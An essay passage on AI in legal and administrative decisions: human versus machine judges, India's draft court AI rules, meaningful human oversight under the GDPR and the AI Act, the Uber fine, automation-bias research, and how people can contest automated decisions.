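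The difference is real, but the first premise may support only a weaker conclusion. People take responsibility for decisions they did not make, as a minister does for her department. A named official could promise to explain each of the model's sentences and get the wrong ones corrected. Ben might find this hollow, since she never thought about him until he complained. Many people would probably accept it for a stopped benefit if she could restore the money the same day, but fewer would accept it if they were in prison.

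### A careless judge

Suppose that Adam's judge never opened his file. She copied the sentence and the reasons from another burglary case, and by luck they fitted his. Adam has had no individual judgement, and nobody has heard him. The judge could be a defendant herself one day, but she never thought about that. The only thing Adam still gains from having a human judge is responsibility, because he can name a person who wronged him. If the model that decided Ben's case took account of every page of his file, Ben got a better hearing than Adam did.

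Tasioulas expects this sort of objection and answers that human judging is valuable partly because a judge always could do it properly, so it is fitting to place hope in human judging in a way that it isn't with software. That is a good reason to keep judges and to insist that they read the file, but it is of little use to Adam.

Careful judges can still disagree widely. Tasioulas reports an American study of randomly allocated asylum applications in which one judge granted 5% and another 88%. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise", and Sunstein argues that an algorithm removes it because the same case gets the same answer on any day. He admits that the answer may be consistently wrong. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) warns against using human failings to justify machine decisions, because deciding about people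 involves special emotional and moral considerations. An applicant assigned to the judge who granted 5% might still prefer an algorithm.

Software can also make carelessness easier. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each one. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee would have been formally responsible for the ruling but would have had little time to consider the claimant's case.

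### A right to a good machine

Huq concludes that people are owed a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one, and that they could enforce this right in court. He applies this view to the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq argues that an error alone doesn't prove that anyone wronged her, since criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. He would ask whether the system was flawed and, if so, fix it for everyone through testing and audits. Human review of individual cases uses money that could pay for this, and may add errors of its own.

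The invented benefits office shows what such a right would leave out. In the usual statistical sense, a model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be unfounded really are unfounded. If the office stops payment on 500 claims with that rating, about 100 people with valid claims lose their money, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Calibration doesn't determine whether 80% is certain enough to stop a payment. Criminal courts, which Huq uses as a comparison, require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict anyone.

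Huq also relied on the practical limits of machines. He thought machine decisions suited high-volume matters with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail, and saw no prospect of machines making ethical judgements well. He was writing in 2020, before language models could draft a passable court judgment, so those limits now protect human judges less. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* says the public's preference for human decisions may also fade.

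### Where courts have drawn the line

In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern (2024), who sits on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, finds a strong belief among judges in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present".

India has drafted detailed rules that reflect this belief, despite strong pressure to automate. Its courts had a backlog of more than 50 million cases in March 2026, which would take human judges over 300 years to clear at the current pace, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. In June, the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) proposed a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly for tasks such as transcription, translation and legal research. But under the draft, only judicial officers may determine questions of law, fact and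 justice. No court may reach an outcome through an algorithm alone, and AI output on sentencing is only advice, which the judge must evaluate independently. The draft also bans risk scores for bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority may relax these prohibitions.

The ban on risk scores has no exception for accurate ones, so it must rest on something besides error, probably a concern for individual judgement. Under a separate rule, an officer who uses AI is solely accountable for the decision and can't use the system's opacity or fabrications as an excuse. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that India's Supreme Court has already taken this approach, holding that a trial court's reliance on fake precedents generated by AI was "misconduct" and not a mere error in deciding.

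Under the draft, Ben's model could not have sentenced him, but a judge could have consulted it and imposed the same 27 months. Gujarat's High Court went further in April 2026 with a policy that prohibits AI in judicial reasoning, drafting orders, bail and sentencing, even if a judge reviews the output, according to Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*. The policy's stated reasons, which TaxGuru reproduces, include gradual over-reliance and "less use of human mind".

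The national rules are a draft, according to the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, and will bind a court only when the relevant chief justice brings them into force, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026). They don't let a litigant choose to have a machine decide her case. Someone who has waited ten years over a small debt might gladly do so. She should arguably be able to give up the claim to a human judge if it exists for her sake, but it isn't hers alone to waive if it exists to keep citizens equal, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think.

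Officers must normally take reasonable care to verify what an AI tool produces. One clause in the draft fits poorly with the rest because it lets the responsible officer skip this check if she records her reasons in writing. She would remain fully accountable, but if the tool had summarised a defendant's evidence, she could sentence him without anyone having checked the summary against what he said.

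## Meaningful human oversight

Under India's draft rules for its courts, a judge can be fully accountable for a decision without having checked the software's work on it. Many other laws also rely on a person to catch software's mistakes. Such oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, and does change it when warranted. The last condition is the hardest to establish. When an official approves nearly everything the software proposes, her signature doesn't show whether the software is nearly always right or she has stopped checking.

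### What an overseer needs

A reviewer without the authority to change a decision can only comment on it. A reviewer can also have formal authority but be unable to use it, as the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities found when DOGE staff overruled him. If a benefits official must write a page to justify releasing a payment but can confirm a stop with one click, she will soon find reasons to confirm.

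An official reviewing a system's output needs information that does not come from the system. If she sees only the words "high risk", she has no basis for questioning them. HMRC's experienced staff could clear some matches in their pilot because they searched payroll records, which the matching had not used. The official also needs to understand the subject, such as what "ordinarily resident" means in law, and the system's typical mistakes.

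Review time is easy to calculate and easy to cut. Reviewing 500 stops a month takes 250 hours at half an hour each, which is work for roughly two full-time officials, but only about 42 hours at five minutes each. The office could describe both arrangements as human review.

Independence means that the reviewer loses nothing by disagreeing with the system. She should not work for the supplier or have a target for the number of stops she confirms. Independence also means forming her own view before she sees the system's answer, which can conflict with her need for information. DWP withholds its fraud scores from staff, which seems right when the official can investigate for herself. If the system holds a fact that she couldn't otherwise find, such as a flight record, the office can show her the fact and still withhold the score.

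An overseer may have the power to intervene and access to the relevant facts but still not care. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) therefore adds self-control and fitting intentions to the requirements for effective oversight.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what control requires when nobody can supervise every step a machine takes. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) came out of the debate on robotic weapons, in which many people demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person controls an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

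- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

HMRC's Child Benefit search did badly on tracking because it responded to passenger lists rather than to whether a family still lived in the UK. Tracing was much less of a problem, since officials had chosen the 12-week rule and piloted it. A benefits office that bought a learned model from a supplier might have the opposite problem, with a model that tracked entitlement quite well but no official who understood how it failed.

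Neither condition requires a person to examine each case. A well-designed payment system could be under meaningful human control even if nobody reviews individual claims, and a clerk who confirms 500 stops without reading them adds no control. This is an advantage of the theory because it directs attention to the system's design and the people who chose it.

It is less clear whose reasons the system should track. A minister may want savings while the statute entitles families to prompt payment. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale, from an operator's immediate intentions to the broader aims of designers and of society. The scale helps describe such a conflict, but someone must still decide which reasons should take priority. For a public office, the purposes that parliament wrote into the law seem the best candidate.

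Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed when a system fails, although she had little control over it. An agency could appear to satisfy the tracing condition by naming a junior official as the overseer and sending her on a short course. The condition would be met only if she could have understood the system, and blaming her would be fair only if she could also have changed the result.

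### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to significant decisions that are "solely" automated. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company or agency may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

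Whether a decision counts as "solely" automated depends on how a human is involved in it. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in Article 22 in its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would be answerable, because SCHUFA would escape Article 22 by not refusing loans itself, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

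The ruling matters for any agency that buys its scores. If officials at the benefits office nearly always stop a payment when the supplier's score is high, the supplier has in effect made the decision, even though an official stopped the payment. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. An official who releases 40 of 500 flagged payments follows the system 92% of the time, and lawyers could argue about whether the official relies strongly on the system or the system is usually right.

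The word "solely" also gives organisations an odd incentive. Article 22's protections, including the right to have a human intervene, apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. A company can therefore avoid the article by adding a reviewer, and it saves the most money by adding the cheapest one that a regulator will accept.

### Uber's drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 of the GDPR concerns drivers who lost access to their work. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands, €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR (Stanciuc 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*).

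The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the regulator's findings. According to the regulator, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts by itself between 2018 and 2022. It temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, and that Uber has since stopped both violations.

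Uber disputes part of this. According to Stanciuc, it says that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise a fare, were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It has appealed, and the law firm Hunton reports that it contests both the findings and the size of the fine. No court has yet ruled. The two sides disagree about whether any permanent deactivations were automated, which records should be able to settle. Since Uber's answer on the temporary suspensions is that they were brief, the dispute over them seems to be about whether losing a few days' work is a significant effect, which it plainly can be for someone who pays rent out of each week's fares.

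In an earlier Dutch case, four Uber drivers challenged deactivations that followed fraud alerts, and here the company did have human reviewers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that in three of the four cases the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court thus expected the company to prove that its oversight was meaningful, which drivers could hardly have disproved because they never see the reviewers at work.

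### The unfinished reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa read the proposal as a move away from Article 22's general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality.

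The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted most of the change. By March 2026 its first compromise had dropped the attempt to weaken the article, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second compromise, explains that the text keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the text also keeps one of the Commission's ideas in recital 38, part of the preamble that guides courts in reading the law. A company claiming that a contract makes an automated decision necessary would not have to show that only a machine could have made it. The draft mandate of June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), retains this point.

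The change could have helped Uber. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against the claim that automation was necessary. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to the earlier drivers' case. They concluded that Uber could have defended automated fraud detection as necessary to its contracts even though people could have done the work. This is a legal prediction, and courts might read the recital more narrowly.

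The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises the position on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and lists no change to automated decisions. That is consistent with the June draft, which would leave Article 22's prohibition unchanged and put its one clarification in the preamble, though a news summary could easily omit a change to the preamble. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they finish, Article 22 applies as it stood when the Dutch regulator fined Uber.

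### Rules that describe the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm the match separately. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

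The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so the invented benefits office would fall under these rules if it were in the EU. The Council adopted a delay to the rules on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The obligations for listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The official reason, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were running late.

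Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of what an overseer needs, but being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. The article also does not require anyone to show that trained and equipped overseers catch errors.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more briefly, in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. A system counts as automated decision-making technology if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This definition is better than the word "solely" alone, because a business can check whether a particular employee's work meets it. It doesn't mention time, though a reviewer with two minutes could hardly do the required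 analysis. Like European law, it gives businesses an incentive to add a reviewer, since a business with a qualifying reviewer escapes the rules on automated decisions altogether.

### Officials who rely on a recommendation

Even when a human really does make the decision, British public law also requires that person to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this test in a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to help. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. He knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage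 without them.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) applies this duty to officials who rely on AI. Huq thinks that when a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry depends on the statute and how heavily officials rely on the system. Applying the duty this way would fill a gap, because the new British safeguards for automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

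However, the duty is not very demanding. Courts mostly let the authority choose its inquiries, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can be extended to such cases, since an authority that relies heavily on a recommendation may act irrationally if it knows nothing about the system's reliability.

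His reply works best against complete ignorance. A benefits office that had never measured how many of its stops were wrong would struggle to pass, but one that had read the supplier's test results might well pass, even if those results were flattering. HMRC would have been an interesting case, because its own pilot had shown that the payroll check was valuable and it then put that check last.

### How well people oversee machines

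These laws rely on a suitably placed person noticing when software is wrong. An experiment in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) gives reason to doubt that this will happen. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong.

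Officials may not defer to algorithms any more than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made hypothetical decisions about the employment of teachers, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the three. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, is a particular problem for oversight because the reviewer's corrections then favour some groups over others, even if the advice itself is fair.

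The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made civil servants more alert. If so, overseers can do better when they have a vivid reason to expect error, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

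Judges in American courts often see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend, and they can depart from what it recommends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used real bail decisions to estimate whether judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, so some judges can oversee it well, but being a judge is not enough to show that someone can.

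Some departures from an algorithm's recommendation reflect a different aim and are not mistakes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend often. A judge may think that 19-year-olds deserve a second chance however likely they are to reoffend. A test that counted only correct predictions would treat that leniency as an error.

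*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as reviewers of automated decisions do. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If this pattern holds, an average reviewer would now be less likely to improve accuracy.

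Research from 2025 has mostly strengthened the doubts:

- Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, used a randomised trial in a Wisconsin county in which a judge saw risk scores in some cases and not in others. The scores did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate. But replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made them worse.
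- Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.
- Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one that its developers had programmed to be fair.
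- Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors advice from a chatbot on six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73% on average, against 85% for those whose advice was sound.

The Wisconsin result, which comes from a real court, is the most favourable to human judgement. It also suggests that a weak algorithm is easier to improve on than a strong one. The doctors' trial is small, but it is the most relevant to the AI Act because its participants had more training than most overseers are likely to get.

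Competence may also fade as people use automated systems. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for pointing out growths. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% after they had become used to it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, officials assigned to watch a system may gradually lose the ability to tell when it is wrong.

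### An official at the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office now has an official examine each of its 500 stops before they take effect. She catches 20 of the 100 wrongful ones. She also releases 20 of the 400 correct ones, perhaps because the claimants wrote persuasive letters. If the 9,500 claims that the system pays are all sound, the month looks like this:

| | System alone | With the official |
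|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | 100 | 80 |
| Correct stops | 400 | 380 |
| Unfounded claims paid | 0 | 20 |
| Claims decided wrongly | 100 | 100 |

Her review leaves 80 people without money they are legally owed. It replaces 20 mistakes against claimants with 20 against taxpayers, so the office decides as many claims wrongly as before. The review is still a gain, leaving aside the staff time it takes, if cutting off an honest family is at all worse than paying a dishonest one for another month. If the office counts a wrongful payment as one unit of harm and a wrongful stop as five, the month's harm falls from 500 units to 420.

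The reviewer also does better than chance. Of the 40 payments she released, 20 went to people with valid claims, compared with about eight if she had chosen at random. But the office can't tell careful work from guessing by the override rate, which is 8% in both cases.

Checking a better source of evidence might prevent more wrongful stops than reading the same file more closely. If the office searched payroll records first and cleared 12% of its matches, as HMRC's pilot did, it would release 60 claimants. If all 60 had valid claims, 40 wrongful stops would remain, half as many as remain after the official's review.

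### Testing oversight before relying on it

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. The policies restrict solely automated decisions, stress that officials keep their discretion, or demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence does not show people can do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial software and let them shift responsibility for its failures to front-line staff.

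Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

To test the official at the benefits office, someone independent must thoroughly investigate a sample of her cases, including those in which she confirmed the stop, to establish the right answers. The office could also plant wrongful stops among her cases, much as DWP mixes in control cases. The sample also has to be large. Fifty stops would contain only about ten wrongful ones, and an official who catches a fifth of them would catch none about one time in ten, so a small trial could easily make her look like a rubber stamp.

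Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person can have roles other than catching errors, such as treating people with dignity, keeping a service going when software fails, and slowing a process down. They agree with Green that simply adding a human often fails, but they want lawmakers to specify the role and then design for it. This is compatible with Green's proposal if the agency states the role in advance. The test for an official whose job is to hear claimants should be whether she listens and can act on what she hears. An agency that promised fewer errors shouldn't be able to justify its human reviewers on grounds of dignity when the errors remain.

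Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, expects overseers to be fallible or biased and borrows remedies from democratic government, including fixed terms, decisions by more than one person, published justifications and the possibility of going to court. These measures limit the damage a poor overseer can do, but they would not help much if two officials both deferred to the same automated score.

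A harder objection is that tests cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant. No one at HMRC would have planted the case of a family that flew out of Belfast and came home by road, because nobody in charge of the matching had thought of it. Even an official with a mediocre score on known errors might have noticed the third letter about such a trip in a week. The office could therefore give a few experienced people time to read files without a quota, and the authority to suspend the whole rule when they find a pattern.

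## Contestability

Contestability means that people affected by a decision have a real chance to challenge it, or the rule behind it, and have it changed. For example, a mother who flew out of Belfast and came home by road knows before any official does that HMRC's travel records are wrong about her. If she can challenge the decision to stop her payment, she doesn't have to rely on a reviewer noticing the mistake.

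An explanation alone does not make a decision contestable, because a claimant can understand exactly why her payment stopped and still have nobody to complain to. An appeal is one way to contest a decision, but people can usually argue only that the office misapplied the rule, not that the rule is wrong. Opting out lets a person avoid a system but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. Lawmakers sometimes treat appeals as a substitute for opting out. In California, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), some businesses need not let people opt out of an automated decision if they offer a proper human appeal. People who help design a system may improve it before it affects anyone, but someone who advised on the wording of a letter still needs a way to object if she receives one that is wrong.

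Computer scientists also write about "recourse", which means telling people what to change to get a better result next time. A bank offers recourse if it tells a rejected borrower to reduce her debts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting, which means demanding that the bank withdraw a decision it has already made. The paper defines contestability as providing information that a layperson can use to make that demand. This standard is useful for people who design explanations, but it is too narrow for judging a benefits office, because a claimant also needs someone who is required to consider her challenge.

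### Citizens as editors

Pettit thinks elections alone cannot give citizens enough control over government. A majority can elect a government that ignores everyone else, and voters have no say in the thousands of decisions that officials make between elections. In *Republicanism* (1997) and later essays, he gives citizens a second role, which he compares to editing. Citizens act as authors when they choose who makes policy. As editors, they can object to laws and decisions and get them changed. Editing matters most to people who are usually outvoted, as benefit claimants often are. Without it, the majority would have uncontrolled power over them, which Pettit calls domination.

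For contestation to work, officials must base decisions on considerations that people can know and dispute. Citizens need a channel for their objections and an impartial body to hear them. Pettit gives no one a veto, so a claimant who loses after a fair hearing has still had her share of control.

People with money can contest more decisions. A software supplier can fight a regulation through several courts, while a family that has just lost its income may struggle to write one letter of appeal. Contestation can then protect the powerful against laws meant to restrain them. Pettit's view seems to need challenges that ordinary people can realistically use, so it matters a great deal who appeals.

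### One decision or the rule behind many

If the benefits office tells a claimant that flight records show a 13-week absence, she might reply that she came home by ferry after five weeks. She might accept the dates but deny that a long trip makes someone a non-resident in law. Or she might object that no office should stop people's money on evidence that is wrong one time in five.

An official can settle the dispute about dates by checking the ferry ticket, but the answer helps only the person appealing. A ruling on the legal meaning of residence could help everyone who has been away for a long time. Parliament should decide how much error to tolerate, because an appeals officer who did so would be making policy.

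Appeals limited to the dispute about dates can leave a bad rule in place for years. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that government systems never replace the criteria in the law with automated ones. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", an applicant must be able to rely on relevant facts that the software never considered. At HMRC, this would mean letting a parent prove ordinary residence with any good evidence, whatever the flight records showed.

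A model that has learned its own criteria is harder to challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the possible grounds by how strongly they support overturning a decision. The strongest is that the decision got the facts wrong, as when the model predicted fraud and the claimant was honest. The next is that the available information about her did not justify the decision, which might be shown by another model, just as accurate overall, that would have cleared her. The two weaker grounds concern errors in the model's treatment of similar cases rather than her own. The paper argues that standard explanations of a model's output can establish only these weaker grounds, even when people add their own intuitions. A claimant can sometimes prove her honesty with documents, but she is unlikely to be able to build a second model for comparison.

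### What a working challenge needs

A challenge can fail at any of several points, so a procedure has to provide all of these, in this order:

1. Notice: the claimant learns of the decision, the software's part in it and how to challenge it, while there is still time to act.
2. Reasons: she learns which facts and which rule led to the result, in enough detail to test them.
3. Standing: the procedure recognises her right to complain, and lets an adviser or association act for her.
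4. An independent forum: someone who did not make the decision, and loses nothing by reversing it, considers her evidence and the full file.
5. A remedy: if she wins, the office restores her money and repairs other damage, such as a fraud marker on her record.
6. Correction of similar cases: the office looks for other people affected by the same mistake and changes the rule or model that caused it.

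Lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on giving people notice of automated decisions and reasons for them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that reasons achieve little without evidence. Someone told only that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check the score or compare her treatment with anyone else's. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the finished cases, challenges succeeded in 101 of the 109 where the people affected got some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they got none.

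These figures exaggerate how much access to evidence helps. Stewart says the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people choose to bring. His coding may add to the difference, because he counted borderline cases as having partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do so. Even with full access to evidence, all six cases against online platforms failed because an American law shields platforms from liability.

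Stewart proposes a right to test a system by changing the inputs. A claimant could ask, for example, what the decision would have been without a 13-week absence, and use the answer in an appeal. The agency would not have to reveal how the model works. Fraudsters could run the same tests to learn what gets through. In high-risk areas, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives, which would reduce this risk but make claimants depend on finding a representative.

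According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), research on human decisions finds that people see an appeal as less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. Abiri argues that the organisation running the system should not choose which complaints the reviewer may hear, and that the reviewer must have access to the record.

Many people never contest decisions that affect them. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply. An agency that counts only the appeals it receives will miss people like these.

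### Designing the procedure

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies contestation procedures in two ways. The first is by how much lawmakers specify in advance. Under a contestation rule, they fix details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint. Under a contestation standard, they establish only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to others. The second is by whether the law sets out only a procedure or also specifies the grounds on which a person should win.

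Existing laws on contesting decisions may specify the process, the grounds for winning, both, or neither. American credit-card law specifies both. It lists what counts as a billing error, gives the customer 60 days to complain and the card company at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and lets the customer withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. American copyright law sets out a detailed process for disputes over material that platforms have taken down, but that process does not decide who is right about the copyright. The EU's right to be forgotten gives people grounds for asking a search engine to remove links about them, but leaves much of the process to the search engine. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision has neither detailed steps nor its own grounds for winning.

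A standard can adapt to very different decisions, but it often lets the organisation that made a decision design the process for challenging it. Precise rules suit benefit claimants better, since few have lawyers to argue about what a standard requires. The credit-card model would also shift the burden of delay from claimants to the benefits office, which would keep paying while it considered a challenge and would have to recover the money from claimants who lost. The office would lose some money, because some claimants would have spent it, but a family challenging a wrong decision to stop its benefits would not go without food while it waited.

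Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) proposes "contestability by design". At a minimum, developers should build systems so that affected people and third parties can effectively ask a human to intervene. Almada would also let people challenge the assumptions behind a system before anyone uses it. For example, parents' groups could have disputed HMRC's use of flight records during the pilot. This goes further than ordinary consultation, in which an agency can proceed without acting on people's comments.

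*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a framework by the researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues that develops the idea to cover a system's whole life. The framework's features include built-in safeguards, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. Its practices include testing before and after launch, and inviting disagreement while developers are still building the model. The paper adds that features are not enough if staff have no reason to take criticism seriously. It draws on observations of German projects developing AI for the police, and it also treats whistleblowing by employees as a form of contestation.

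Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, warns against reducing the right to contest a decision to a right to human intervention. An office could have a person review a claimant's file again without ever responding to her argument. Contesting a decision means arguing about its substance, so someone has to answer the argument.

### Rights to an explanation and to contest

Four recent or current laws give people different combinations of these rights, and they differ most on decisions in which a person took part.

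| Law | Covers decisions with meaningful human involvement? | Right to an explanation | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| British rules since February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
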